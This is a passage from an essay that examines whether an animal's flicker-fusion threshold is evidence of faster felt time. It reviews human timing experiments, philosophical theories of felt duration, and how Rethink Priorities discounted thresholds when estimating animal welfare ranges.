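In the first, 12 people watched a white disc for between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds. On some trials they had to touch the screen as soon as the disc changed, and on others they kept a finger on a key. They then said whether the disc had lasted a short or a long time compared with the others. When they were preparing to reach, a disc could be 85 milliseconds (about 7%) shorter and still seem as long as one on the other trials.

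In one further experiment, nine people prepared to identify a letter instead of reaching, and the disc did not seem any longer. In another, twelve other people always had to reach but only sometimes knew in which direction, and the disc seemed 68 milliseconds longer when they knew. The lengthening therefore seems to depend on preparing a specific movement, not on general alertness.

The other two experiments tested vision itself. In one, 12 people judged whether a spot flickering at between 3 and 12 Hz was slow or fast. The flicker looked 0.14 Hz slower while they prepared to reach. In the other, 11 people looked for a C or a G in a stream of letters that changed about every 47 milliseconds. In the final 300 milliseconds before the reach, they identified the letter 7.2 percentage points more often than when they stayed still. Hagura and colleagues concluded that the brain takes in visual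 information faster just before a movement, and that time seems to slow as a result.

Unlike the oddball experiment, this one found that perceived duration and flicker rate changed in the same direction. However, flicker rate shifted by less than 2% (0.14 Hz at around 8 Hz), compared with about 7% for duration. Hagura and colleagues attribute this difference in size to the tasks, since people's judgements of duration and frequency don't always change together. If flicker near the limit of vision also looked 2% slower, and the threshold rose to match, a threshold of 60 Hz would become about 61 Hz, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between testing sessions.

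The letter test is the closest the study came to measuring temporal resolution, but the letters always changed at the same speed, so people may have seen them more clearly without seeing them faster. The researchers would have had to vary the speed to find out whether preparation raised the fastest rate at which people could read the letters. The experiments also used different groups of people, so they cannot show that those for whom time stretched most were the ones who saw best. The flicker result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.039).

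*Perceptual lengthening of visual time throughout learning of hand-reaching actions* supports part of the finding. It cites another group that found lengthening under similar conditions, and adds that time seems compressed during the movement and expanded again afterwards. This makes the effect harder to explain by a general speed-up, unless the brain slows down during the movement.

The letters in this experiment changed at nearly the same rate as the digits at the daytime limit in the fall experiment, but people improved before a reach and not during a fall. This may be because the fallers had no movement to prepare.

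### How long a flickering light seems to last

The remaining experiments reverse the method by changing the flicker and measuring felt duration. Besides measuring thresholds and brain rhythms, Herbst and colleagues had their 30 participants compare pairs of lights through the goggles and say which had lasted longer. One light always lasted two seconds and flickered at 165.7 Hz, which looks steady to everyone. The other lasted between 0.5 and 3.5 seconds and flickered at one of 11 rates, seven of which are in the table.

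| Flicker rate (Hz) | Flashes in two seconds | How much longer the light seemed (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 8 | 0.66 |
| 15.7 | 31 | 0.50 |
| 31.1 | 62 | 0.35 |
| 41.7 | 83 | 0.19 |
| 55.4 | 111 | −0.02 |
| 62.3 | 125 | −0.18 |
| 165.7 | 331 | −0.22 |

A light flickering at 3.9 Hz needed to last only 1.34 seconds to match the steady-looking two-second light, which implies that the flicker stretched felt duration by about 49%. The paper's summary instead describes a two-second flicker that seemed to last 2.7 seconds, a stretch of about 35%. The fastest flicker should have scored zero against itself, so the last row shows a bias in the method. Herbst and colleagues therefore compared every other rate with that row.

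Eight flashes lengthened the felt duration of two seconds much more than 83 did, although people could usually see both flickers. This does not fit the idea that each flash adds a moment of experience. Herbst and colleagues think the effect depends on how noticeable the changes are. In each person, flicker above the threshold had no effect on felt duration, even when the brain's electrical rhythm was still following it.

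This last result is less clear-cut than it looked. *Effect of change saliency and neural entrainment on flicker-induced time dilation* (2020) describes five experiments meant to separate the effect of noticeable flicker from that of neural entrainment, the tendency of brain rhythms to fall into step with a rhythmic stimulus. In the first, the researchers measured each person's threshold, set 14 small lights to flicker 5 Hz below or above it, and compared them with steady lights over about 0.7 seconds. The lights seemed to last 13% longer when all of them flickered visibly and 9% longer when half did. When none did, the difference was 2%, which the researchers count as no effect. In a second experiment, the number of visibly flickering lights stayed equal, and adding invisible flicker to some displays made no difference.

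The next experiments combined two flicker rates, each too fast to see. Two rhythms together can produce a slower one, called a beat, whose rate is the difference between theirs, so the brain might synchronize with a slow rhythm that nobody sees. A mixture of 71.4 and 83.3 Hz had no effect on felt duration in ten people. A mixture of 55.5 and 62.5 Hz made two seconds seem 4% longer to 17 people, while visible flicker at 6.9 Hz made it seem 28% longer. When ten other people tried to tell the invisible mixture from a steady light, they were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

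The researchers attribute the 4% to entrainment, but their brain recordings showed a response at 55.5 Hz and not the 7 Hz beat that was supposed to cause it. One of the researchers also took part in the first four experiments, which is an avoidable weakness. Flicker below the threshold clearly affects judged duration far more than flicker above it, but the case that flicker above the threshold has no effect is weaker than Herbst and colleagues suggested.

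It is well established that visible flicker lengthens felt duration. In a more recent preregistered study, *Toward understanding the role of visual hierarchy in flicker-induced time dilation*, 19 people judged four kinds of flickering images to last longer than still ones, by similar amounts. These experiments show that a light seems to last longer when a person can see it flicker than when it looks steady, but none shows that people with higher thresholds experience more time. An animal with a threshold of 146 Hz might judge a lamp flickering at 100 Hz to last a little longer than we would, but judge the duration of a steady lamp or an ache exactly as we do.

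### Judged length and the feeling of time passing

Nearly all of these results concern judged duration. The participants pressed a key to say which light had lasted longer or whether a disc was long or short, or they used a stopwatch to reproduce a duration from memory. The experiments cannot show whether a person answered "longer" for a flickering light because it felt longer, or because she took the number of visible changes as a cue to its length even though it felt no longer.

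Judgements of length would be more useful evidence here if they generally agreed with people's reports of how fast time is passing. *As time goes by*, a study of people watching films while receiving brain stimulation, treats the two as separate parts of time experience, along with the perception of order and simultaneity. Droit-Volet and colleagues' experiments with tones suggest that the two are separate for intervals of up to about half a minute.

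The stimuli in the experiments above all lasted four seconds or less, a range in which people's judgments of duration were unrelated to their judgments of how fast time passed. If the same holds for lights and pictures, a two-second flicker that people judge to be 2.7 seconds long is not evidence that time seemed to pass slowly during it. Longer intervals, where the two judgments are related, would be a better place to look for a link. But if people often infer the speed of time from the clock, as Wearden and colleagues argue, the two judgments would agree even if nothing had felt slow.

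Reports of how fast time passes are imperfect too. The lack of a correlation over short intervals might partly arise because people barely notice how fast time passes during a three-second tone. That would be a reason to distrust the reports, but it would not make duration judgements a measure of felt duration.

Measures of how fast things look come closest to the experience itself. Hagura and colleagues found that flicker appeared to slow slightly, while Pariyadath and Eagleman found no slowing. But the second study tested flicker in only six people, so it could easily have missed a shift of less than 2%.

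### People with fast eyes and people with slow ones

Another way to test the link would be to compare people, whose thresholds differ widely.

Herbst and colleagues came nearest to such a comparison. At any one flicker rate, the people who saw the light flicker more often also judged it to last longer. The correlation was 0.14, so differences in seeing flicker accounted for about 2% of the variance in judged duration. This result applies to particular flickering lights, and it is what we would expect if visible change makes a light seem to last longer. Neither Herbst and colleagues nor Haarlem and colleagues examined whether people with high thresholds found time slower in general.

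The answers would also be hard to interpret. Suppose one person has twice as much felt time as another. If both hear a two-second tone, both will probably say it lasted two seconds, because each learned from clocks how long a second is. Comparing their answers would not reveal the difference. Asking whether time usually passes slowly would not help either, since each person is used to her own pace.

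A study could instead measure whether people with high thresholds think or decide faster. That would test the second link of the argument, from the speed of vision to the speed of the brain as a whole, but not whether a faster brain has more felt time.

### What the human evidence implies for other species

If larger experiments confirmed that a person's flicker threshold stays the same while time seems to slow down, the threshold would not itself be what changes with felt time. The two could still be related across species. When you run upstairs, you breathe faster and your lung capacity stays the same, yet mammal species with larger lungs generally breathe more slowly, because both traits depend on body size. The flicker threshold could likewise be a fixed feature of each animal that goes with its usual pace of experience because evolution adjusted them together.

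This is close to Schukraft's defence of the maximum threshold, which does not fall when a person walks into a dim room. A null result in people is compatible with that defence, but the defence must then rely on comparisons between species, such as evidence that animals with fast eyes also have fast brains, and that evidence is mixed. Mammals' breathing rates can be counted without knowing anything about their lungs, but no one can independently measure how much time a flycatcher feels pass to see whether it rises with the bird's threshold.

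In the fall experiment, people's judgements of duration stretched, but they did not gain the extra detail that a slowed film would provide. This removes one reason for believing that finer temporal resolution and slower time go together, which is that slow-motion film makes the link seem obvious. The video of blowflies "as seen by" a flycatcher relies on that impression.

A positive result would not have settled the question either. Hagura and colleagues found changes of a few per cent in the seconds before a movement, which do not show what effect a lasting, 2.4-fold difference between two species would have. A more useful experiment would measure ordinary flicker thresholds while people report, over minutes rather than seconds, how fast time is passing. Fatigue and some drugs shift the threshold temporarily, so researchers could also test whether time feels different when the threshold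 changes.

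## Theories of felt duration and what each makes of a high threshold

The experiments on people found little sign that a person's flicker threshold changes with felt duration. Whether a bird's higher threshold is still evidence of more felt time depends on what felt duration is, which philosophers disagree about.

Theories of felt duration disagree partly about which process makes time feel slow or fast. *Slow time perception can be learned* (Buckley, 2014) lists four possible explanations of why time seems to slow in an emergency: the senses record more per second, the brain samples more of what they record, the brain processes its samples faster, or memory stores more. A flicker threshold bears mainly on how much the senses record. If felt duration depends on recording or sampling, a high threshold could be evidence of more felt time. If it depends on the speed of thought, a high threshold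 is evidence only if animals with fast senses also tend to think fast.

### Counting frames

Von Baer thought that people measure time in moments, each as long as it takes to become conscious of an impression. Merino-Rajme's *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration* (2014) gives the clearest modern version of this idea. She holds that experience comes in quanta, or experiential frames, each of which presents a brief arrangement of sights, sounds and feelings as a single whole. Every quantum feels one unit long, whatever it contains. A brief event, such as a handclap, feels as long as the share of its quantum that it seems to take up, and a longer event, such as a symphony, feels as long as the number of quanta it fills.

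The argument that vision works in frames starts from illusions. A film camera takes pictures at intervals, so a wheel that makes slightly less than a full turn between pictures seems to creep backwards on screen. People can see the same illusion when they watch a spinning disc in constant light, which suggests that vision also takes samples.

Mogensen reviews a more exact test, which Michael Herzog and colleagues published in 2020. People watched a stream of vertical lines, some of which had a small offset to one side. When two offsets in opposite directions came within 450 milliseconds of each other, they cancelled out in what people saw. The brain might use a sliding window, always combining whatever arrived in the last 450 milliseconds or so. Or it might use separate windows, each of which closes before the next opens.

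To distinguish a sliding window from a series of separate ones, the researchers used three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. Only the first and second cancelled out, although the second and third were just 160 milliseconds apart and should have affected each other if the window were sliding. Apparently a window opened around the first offset and closed before the third, which fell into the next window.

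The evidence for frames is disputed. The spinning disc might show only that the brain samples motion at intervals, not that all of a person's experience comes in frames. Herzog's group writes of gaps between conscious percepts, but Mogensen thinks the results support only sudden changes in what people experience. Consciousness might hold one content until the next replaces it, as a liquid-crystal screen holds a picture until it refreshes. Researchers also disagree about how long a frame would be. One proposal is that the brain's alpha rhythm, at 8 to 12 cycles a second, sets the pace, which would make a frame about 100 milliseconds long, not 450.

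Another objection is that nobody notices any frames. William James wrote in 1890 that consciousness "does not appear to itself chopped up in bits". Merino-Rajme answers that we form a rough impression of how many quanta an event has taken. Mogensen suggests that a defender could instead say that the number of frames determines felt duration whether or not the subject has any sense of that number. A change in the frame rate might still be noticeable, because shorter frames would reveal details that usually blur, such as the small corrections a hunting fly makes to its path.

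If frames get shorter, the mind separates events more finely and has more frames per second. Of all the theories, this one supports the flicker inference best, since a high threshold could be a sign of a high frame rate. But in people, flicker and frames have very different timescales. People can see flicker at 50 Hz, even though more than 20 flashes arrive within one 450-millisecond frame. The brain must therefore register the flicker with finer timing than the frame, and include it in the percept as a feature of the light, much as it includes the light's colour.

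If Herzog and colleagues are right about the window, the flicker threshold is not the frame rate of experience. Inferring faster experience from a higher threshold then requires a further premise, that species with higher thresholds have proportionally shorter windows. The table shows how much the conclusion about the pied flycatcher depends on this premise.

| | Person | Flycatcher, if its window is the same as ours | Flycatcher, if its window shrinks in proportion |
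|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker threshold | 60 Hz | 146 Hz | 146 Hz |
| Length of window | 450 ms | 450 ms | 185 ms |
| Cycles at the threshold in one window | 27 | 66 | 27 |
| Frames in ten seconds | 22 | 22 | 54 |

In the middle column, the bird sees finer detail within each frame but has the same number of frames as a person, so by Merino-Rajme's measure it has no more felt time. Both columns are consistent with everything known about the flycatcher's flicker threshold. Choosing between them would require an experiment like Herzog's on birds, which would be difficult but would test the frame theory's claim about birds far more directly than another measurement of flicker.

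Even then, the answer would apply only to minds whose experience comes in frames rather than continuously. Merino-Rajme's later work *The Fragmentation of Felt Time* considers why time flies when we are absorbed in music, even though listening to music requires us to experience time. Her explanation is that attentive engagement breaks up felt time. If so, felt time depends on what a creature is doing as well as on its species, and a maximum threshold, which is fixed for each animal, could not show how much felt time passes in a given hour.

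### Packing in information

Someone who doubts that experience comes in frames could still hold that a mind with more felt time processes more information each second. Peter Tse and colleagues proposed something like this in 2004 to explain why an unexpected item in a series seems to last longer than the others. In one of their experiments, a red disc shown for 800 milliseconds seemed to last as long as the black discs in the series, which were shown for 1,050 milliseconds. They suggested that the unexpected item seems to last longer because the brain processes more information while it is shown.

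Measuring felt duration by the amount of information in awareness looks promising for the flicker inference, because an eye that separates more flashes per second can pass on more information per second. *Subjective Duration* (Lee, 2013) argues that this approach is mistaken. Lee, a philosopher, imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly, whose senses both work as they should. An event lasting one second feels to Slowly as an event lasting two seconds feels to Quickly. Lee rejects the natural assumption that each stretch of their experience has an inner length, which is part of what the experience is like, and that Slowly's experiences are longer by this measure. He argues that no such length exists and that measuring the amount of information in awareness cannot provide one.

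One of his arguments is that a single inner measure would have to stretch the whole stream of experience at once. Pariyadath and Eagleman tested that prediction and did not confirm it. This is a good argument against using the unexpected-item illusion as a model of faster inner time. It is a weaker argument against a lifelong difference in inner time between species, which could affect all the senses even if a single surprise does not.

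Another argument depends on how the mind represents change. Lee favours what he calls an atomistic view of temporal experience. On one such view, a very brief experience can represent a longer stretch of time, as a single sentence can describe a whole day. An experience then need not last as long as the time it represents, so it is less clear what an inner measure would measure.

It is also unclear which information to count. Each human optic nerve has about a million fibres, and a honeybee's eye has about 5,000 lenses. If each fibre or lens delivers one signal that can change as fast as the flicker threshold allows, about 60 times per second in humans and 240 in bees, a human eye passes on 60 million changes per second and a bee's eye 1.2 million. This comparison is crude because fibres and lenses are not really equivalent, but the difference is fiftyfold. By this count, the bee takes in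 far less per second than we do despite its higher threshold, and large animals with slow eyes would often have the most felt time.

A defender could count only the changes in each signal and ignore the number of signals, which would put the bee ahead again. But she would then need a reason, beyond information density, why felt time should depend on the speed of each channel rather than the total information the animal takes in. A person who covers one eye loses a good deal of visual information, yet a second does not seem any shorter.

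Lee's own proposal is that an experience has a felt length only in the sense that it seems afterwards to have lasted a certain time. Five minutes of pain may seem longer in retrospect to Slowly than to Quickly, although neither is wrong about its length. On this view, a flycatcher's threshold would matter only if it affected how long things seem to the bird afterwards. The nearest human evidence is that visible flicker makes a light seem to last longer, but little follows from this about anything other than flickering lights.

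Lee's proposal has difficulty with minds that cannot remember the recent past. Mogensen imagines a creature that remembers nothing from even a second ago and is in pain sometimes for one minute and sometimes for two. It cannot tell the longer pain from the shorter, so in Lee's sense the longer pain would not have a greater felt duration. Mogensen thinks we can avoid this result by building up the felt duration of a long event from its parts, none of which the creature has to remember. But then we need to know what the felt duration of each part consists in, which Lee's proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

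### The pace of thought

Lee also considers the possibility that we experience the length of outside events relative to processes inside us, much as we may see the size of objects relative to our own bodies. Arstila and Phillips (2013, *Perceiving the Passing of Time*) have both developed versions of this idea, in which time feels slow when thought speeds up relative to events.

Phillips starts with a rock climber whose fall lasts one second but seems to her to last ten. He wants to keep the intuitive idea that an experience lasts as long as the event seems to last, but this appears to imply, absurdly, that she has ten seconds of experience, nine of them after she hits the ground. His solution is that she perceives the fall's duration only in relation to everything else in her mind, never as ten seconds. During that one second, her mind contains far more thought, memory and imagination than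 usual. Her experience lasts one second, but she judges it to be ten because that much thinking normally takes ten seconds.

This also explains why survivors of accidents often say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. Most people in Noyes and Kletti's surveys reported slowed time, and in one survey 68% of those who had believed they were about to die reported faster thoughts. If a survivor had simply perceived a slowed world, her own thinking should have seemed normal. Phillips thinks she perceives only the ratio between thoughts and events, so she can say that the world was slow, taking her usual rate of thinking as the standard, or that her mind was fast, taking the usual speed of events as the standard.

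Phillips adds that an illusion of slow time would not be useful. If a sabre-toothed tiger were running towards you, seeing it move more slowly would give you no more seconds in which to escape. Thinking faster would be useful, because you could plan more before the tiger arrived.

Arstila proposes a mechanism involving the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem that releases norepinephrine across much of the brain. Norepinephrine sharpens attention and speeds up decisions. In experiments on monkeys, the locus coeruleus responded to important stimuli within 100 to 150 milliseconds, fast enough to make a difference in a car crash. Arstila also thinks that people have a background sense of how fast things normally happen, and that this sense adjusts to gradual change. On this account, coffee speeds up thought without making the world look slow because caffeine takes effect slowly enough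 for the drinker to adapt.

Phillips and Arstila both reject the assumption of Stetson and colleagues that time can feel slower only if the senses separate events more finely. If they are right to reject it, a high flicker threshold is not in itself evidence of a faster rate of experience.

The theory is also hard to apply to other animals. Mogensen points out that nobody has said what an amount of thought is. We can perhaps ignore this when comparing two people, because their minds work in similar ways. He says that comparing very different minds may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. Phillips says that waking life, at least in self-conscious humans, is full of thinking, imagining and remembering. A tsetse fly, if it has any experience, may do none of these things, and would then have nothing against which to compare the speed of events.

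Arstila's point about adaptation raises another problem. A flycatcher that had always thought faster than we do would be used to it, so the theory implies that the bird feels more time only if we also adopt Mogensen's working definition.

Phillips takes a thought experiment from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke in which everything on Speeded-Up Earth happens twice as fast as it does here, including everything in people's heads. Phillips holds that a person there and her counterpart here have exactly the same experience of duration, though Peacocke used the case to argue the opposite. If the flycatcher thought 2.4 times as fast as we do, and the flies it chased darted 2.4 times as fast as the balls we catch, the ratio of thought to events would be the same for the bird as for us. By Phillips's measure, the bird's chase would then feel about as long, relative to the thinking that went on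 during it, as a catch does to a cricketer, although it would be over much sooner.

### What an animal can do

Phillips thinks we are directly aware of our thoughts, and so of how fast they go. Arstila thinks we notice a change in our own speed mainly through what we do, for example when less than usual happens in the world while we shift our attention. He cites a patient with Parkinson's disease whom the neurologist William Goody described. The man moved very slowly, but his movements seemed normal to him unless he looked at the clock on the wall, which seemed to be going exceptionally fast.

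The philosopher Simon Prosser gives action a larger role in his book *Experiencing Time* (2016). According to Lee's *Explaining away temporal flow* (2017), one of the book's aims is to debunk the idea that we perceive time itself passing. If we don't, a difference in how fast time seems to pass must be a difference in something else. On the view associated with Prosser, it is a difference in what the subject can do, so an interval feels longer to a creature that could do more in it.

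Small, quick animals do well by this measure. Mogensen reports that some hunting flies complete a chase in about a quarter of a second. In that time a fly can respond about ten times, while a person can press a button only once. Small mammals also have faster reflexes than large ones. The actions of small animals may therefore be better evidence than their vision that they live faster.

A high flicker threshold would be evidence of more felt time only if it went with faster action, and mammals' estimated reflex speeds often don't match their thresholds. A rat, for example, would have more felt time than a person if judged by its speed of action, but less if judged by its flicker threshold.

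The action view requires a way to count actions, just as Arstila and Phillips need a way to count thoughts. A fly makes many small turns in the second it takes a person to say a few words, and it is not clear which of them has done more. Many of the fastest movements are also reflexes that may involve no experience. If a fly feels nothing when it turns, it is hard to see how being able to make ten turns in a quarter of a second could make that time feel longer.

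Paralysis is another difficulty. A person who suddenly cannot move can do almost nothing in a minute, yet few would expect the minute to feel almost instantaneous. A defender can reply that shifting attention and making decisions also count as things a person can do. That seems right, but it brings the view close to the one that compares the speed of thought with the speed of events. How long a paralysed person's minute feels then depends on how fast she thinks, and a flicker threshold is no better a guide to speed of thought here than it was for that earlier view.

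### The slow-motion film

Many people who find the flicker inference plausible are picturing a slow-motion film. Lee opens his paper with slow-motion film of a hummingbird's wings, which beat far too fast for us to see in real time, and suggests that other creatures might always experience the world this way.

The comparison with a slow-motion camera is right about detail. Such a camera takes many pictures a second, each with a short exposure, so beating wings appear in distinct positions instead of as a blur. An eye with a high flicker threshold gains something similar because its photoreceptors blur successive moments together less. A pied flycatcher can probably see movements in a fly's flight that we would see only in slow-motion film.

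A slow-motion film depends on two separate speeds. If a camera records 240 pictures a second and a projector shows them at 24, a one-second event takes ten seconds to watch. The detail comes from the camera, and the slowness comes from the projector. If the projector also ran at 240 pictures a second, the audience would see the event at its ordinary speed, with whatever extra detail their eyes could pick up. In this comparison, a flicker threshold is evidence about the camera's speed, or how finely an animal's vision resolves changes over time, but not about the projector's speed, or how long events feel to the animal.

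The comparison with slow-motion film also assumes a viewer whose own pace stays the same, and the flycatcher has no second viewer inside its head watching at a human pace. Even if the bird thought at our speed while its eyes worked faster, it would only receive more pictures per second, and that is no reason for the world to look slow, as Arstila argued about people.

The comparison works even less well for slow eyes. If a high threshold were like slow motion, a low one should be like time-lapse film, and a leatherback turtle, with a threshold a quarter of ours, should see everything at about four times the speed. Time-lapse film shows movements that are too slow for us to see, such as a plant curling round a support. But an eye that blurs anything faster than 15 Hz only loses the fast changes, and does not make the plant's growth any easier to see. To see the plant move, an animal would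 have to compare the plant's positions over a much longer span, which a low flicker threshold does not enable it to do. A fast fly would look blurred to the turtle, as it does to a person in a dim room, but the blur would not make the fly look faster.

Watching slow motion does not necessarily make time seem longer either. In an experiment reported in *Slow motion in films and video clips*, people underestimated the length of slow-motion excerpts, but judged normal-speed excerpts more accurately or overestimated them. The comparison is imperfect because the normal-speed clips played three times in a row, and the participants were judging duration, not reporting how long it felt.

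Arstila suggests a different reading of the film comparison. He thinks that in an emergency each snapshot seems to last longer, so people feel they have more time to examine it, but they take in no more snapshots per second than usual. One of Noyes and Kletti's subjects, who had narrowly avoided a train, said he saw the engineer's face as if in a film running so slowly that the frames moved jerkily. We would expect jerky motion from an ordinary number of pictures shown slowly, whereas many more pictures should have made the motion look smooth.

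Arstila gives the example of Eadweard Muybridge's photographs from the 1870s, which settled whether a galloping horse ever has all four feet off the ground. Muybridge needed a short exposure to catch the legs without blurring them, and his viewers needed time to study the prints. A flycatcher's threshold of 146 Hz is evidence that its eyes have something like a short exposure. To find out whether the bird also has more time to look, we would have to study how fast it attends and decides.

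## From thresholds to welfare per second

Animal charities have to decide what to fund before philosophers agree on what felt duration is. To choose well between, say, getting laying hens out of cages and improving the water that farmed fish live in, they need some way to compare what a hen and a fish would gain. Rethink Priorities took up the question to help animal advocates divide their money among species and funders divide theirs between animals and people. If species differ in their rate of experience, and that rate affects welfare, it multiplies every pleasure and pain an animal has.

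Nobody can measure felt time directly, so Schukraft looked for a measurable proxy that might rise and fall with it. The flicker threshold was an obvious candidate because, by his count, it was already known for at least 70 species. Thresholds are also quantities, not just ranks, so they might indicate the size of a difference as well as its direction. A yellowfin tuna's threshold is twice a loggerhead turtle's, so perhaps the tuna has twice as much felt time. Thresholds also put animals in an order that few people would have guessed. Schukraft thought this useful in itself, as a reminder that our usual ranking of animals may owe something to prejudice.

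### Schukraft's estimate

In 2020 Schukraft estimated how likely it is that the proxy works. He built the estimate from credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). He gave 0.45 to the claim that people sometimes experience real changes in felt time, as opposed to misjudging how long something took. If they do, he thought it very likely (0.9) that species differ in their normal rate of experience. If they don't, he thought it only slightly more likely than not (0.55). The chance that they don't is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so his credence that species differ is:

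0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.71

Supposing that species do differ, he gave a further 0.55 to the claim that flicker thresholds roughly track the differences under ideal conditions:

0.71 × 0.55 ≈ 0.39

He was 90% confident that the right figure lies between 0.33 and 0.45.

Schukraft's "ideal conditions" are comparisons between day-active mammals or birds that rely mainly on sight, so the 0.39 does not apply to a honeybee, a trout or an octopus. His credence that thresholds track felt time under all conditions was only 0.01 even assuming that species differ in felt time, so it was less than 1% overall.

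Under the formula, if experiments on people made us certain that felt time slows down in an emergency, his estimate would rise to 0.9 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50. If they made us certain that it never does, his estimate would fall to 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30. Most of the doubt would remain either way, because it concerns whether animals with faster vision also experience time faster, which no experiment on people can answer.

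Schukraft doubted that thresholds would be much use without other measures. He also warned against putting them into cost-effectiveness estimates, which compare how much good different projects do for the same money, without careful thought. He thought we should trust a comparison of two animals' thresholds less the more the animals differ in body, habitat and ancestry.

### The naive multiplier

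The calculation he warned against divides an animal's threshold by the human threshold, which is about 60 Hz. A chicken's threshold is 87 Hz, and 87/60 = 1.45, so each second of a chicken's pain would count as 1.45 seconds of equally intense human pain. Because an hour has 60 minutes, an animal's threshold in hertz is also the number of minutes of human pain that would equal an hour of the animal's. An hour would count as 87 minutes for a chicken and about 200 minutes for a honeybee, whose threshold of about 200 Hz gives a multiplier of about 3.3.

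Schukraft lists salmon at about 72 Hz and trout at about 27 Hz, so on the naive calculation an hour of a salmon's pain matters as much as 2 hours 40 minutes of a trout's. He gives other pairs of similar animals with very different thresholds, such as geckos at 20 Hz and iguanas at 80 Hz. Hermit crabs, people, locusts and goldfish, by contrast, all fall between 53 and 67 Hz. He thinks much of the variation within fish, reptiles, insects and mammals reflects how heavily each species uses its eyes, and probably has nothing to do with felt time.

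The multiplier also depends on the human threshold. Haarlem and colleagues found an average of 49.6 Hz in young adults, and dividing by that instead of 60 Hz raises the chicken's multiplier from 1.45 to 1.75.

Schukraft's credence shrinks these numbers. Suppose there is a 0.39 chance that the chicken's multiplier is 1.45, and that otherwise chickens and people have the same rate of experience. The expected multiplier is:

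0.39 × 1.45 + 0.61 × 1 ≈ 1.18

An hour of a chicken's pain then counts for a little over 70 minutes of a person's. The second half of the sum is a simplification because it uses a ratio of 1 for all of the remaining 0.61 probability. About 0.29 of that is the chance that species do not differ at all, and about 0.32 is the chance that they differ in ways the threshold doesn't track. In the latter case, chickens might be faster or slower than people, and we use 1 only because we don't know which.

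An expected multiplier also depends on which animal serves as the unit. For a flycatcher, the same method gives 0.39 × 2.43 + 0.61 ≈ 1.56 human hours for each of the bird's hours. If we instead calculate the value of a human hour in flycatcher hours, we get 0.39 × 0.41 + 0.61 ≈ 0.77, which implies that a bird's hour is worth 1.30 of ours. Both calculations are correct, but averaging ratios and then inverting the result is not the same as inverting them first and then averaging. Using the human hour as the unit always gives the higher result for the other species. There is a case for doing so, since human pain is the only kind we know at first hand, but that choice alone raises the flycatcher's multiplier by 20%.

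All of this assumes that felt time is proportional to the threshold. Schukraft's 0.39 is his credence in the weaker claim that thresholds *roughly track* felt time, which could hold even if they only ranked species in the right order. If felt time rose with the square root of the threshold, the multiplier before discounting would be 1.2 for the chicken and 1.8 for the honeybee, and discounting would reduce the chicken's to 1.08. If it rose with the square, the chicken's would be 2.1 before discounting. We cannot choose among these curves because nobody has an independent measure of felt time for any other species.

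Strict proportionality also fails at the bottom of the scale. Under it, the giant African land snail, at 0.57 Hz, would have 34 seconds of felt time for each of our hours. A blind animal would have none, but a blind dog can clearly still suffer for a long time. So the threshold could at most be proportional to felt time among animals that see well.

### Brain energy instead of eye speed

Tomasik thinks the flicker threshold is the wrong thing to measure even if it does reflect how fast a brain runs. He compares brains with computers, whose performance depends on both the number of cycles per second and the work done in each cycle. He suggests that the moral importance of a brain's visual processing might be the number of images it processes per second multiplied by the complexity of the processing on each. Small animals may do better on speed and large ones on complexity. Since speed and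 complexity both use energy, he proposes the brain's metabolic rate, or some function of it, as a better proxy.

He draws an analogy with gross domestic product, which measures an economy's total output without requiring us to know how each factory works. Brain energy use is a reasonable stand-in for activity because most of the energy goes to signalling. In one estimate he cites for the brain's grey matter, 47% of the energy goes to nerve impulses and 34% to the effects of the chemical signal that follows them, compared with 13% for keeping cells ready to fire.

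Using brain energy as the proxy reverses the ranking. Tomasik cites a study in which a brain's energy use rises with its volume to the power 0.86. A brain with a thousandth of the volume of another would then use about 2.6 times as much energy per gram, which weakly fits the idea that small brains run fast, but only about 1/380 as much energy in total. A second of a honeybee's pain counts for almost nothing beside a second of ours when weighted by brain energy, though it counts for more than ours when weighted by flicker fusion.

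Tomasik acknowledges that energy use is an imperfect proxy. The cerebellum, which coordinates movement, uses about as much energy per nerve impulse as the circuits for pleasure and pain, although presumably only the latter matter here. Cold-blooded animals probably use less energy than warm-blooded ones with brains of the same size, and he cannot tell whether this means their experiences count for less or their brains are more efficient. If neurons use the same amount of energy in large and small brains, measuring energy is little more than counting neurons.

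The underlying disagreement is about what makes a second of pain worse. Someone who thinks an animal has one stream of experience, which can be more or less intense, has no reason to give a pain more weight because more neurons were active during it. Tomasik thinks the amount of processing matters morally. Brain energy is a plausible measure of that amount, but it is not a better measure of felt time, since a large slow brain and a small fast one could use the same energy.

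### What Rethink Priorities did with the thresholds

Despite Schukraft's warning, the organisation did use thresholds in its numbers, though in a discounted form. *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) gives welfare ranges for 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can be in, on a scale where the human range is 1. The researchers estimated it mainly from a large review of traits that might affect how intense an animal's feelings can be, such as its ability to learn and make decisions. They then adjusted the results for the probability that the species has feelings at all, and for its flicker threshold.

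| Species | Median welfare range | From the 5th to the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

Rethink Priorities made its flicker adjustment because of Schukraft's work. It cites his credence of about 70% that species differ in ways that matter morally, and about 40% that thresholds roughly track those differences under ideal conditions. The 40% already includes the 70%, so a similar adjustment should discount by 0.4. Multiplying the two to get 0.28 would count one doubt twice. Some species have higher thresholds than humans, so the adjustment helps some models produce welfare ranges greater than the human one.

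One objection to this practice is that Schukraft's 40% was for ideal conditions. Of the 11 species, only chickens clearly meet those conditions. The other ten include shrimp, crabs, crayfish and silkworms. For a bee or an octopus, Schukraft's own reasoning supports a much smaller adjustment, and perhaps none.

The other objection is that a welfare range that includes a flicker adjustment mixes the intensity of experience with its speed. Rethink Priorities explains that a range of 0.5 means that the animal's best and worst experiences are half as intense as ours at a given time, and that anyone comparing whole lives should then multiply by lifespan. An adjusted range is closer to welfare per second of clock time than to intensity. Multiplying it by lifespan in clock time does no harm, but an analyst who multiplied the published range by lifespan in felt time would count the animal's speed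 of experience twice.

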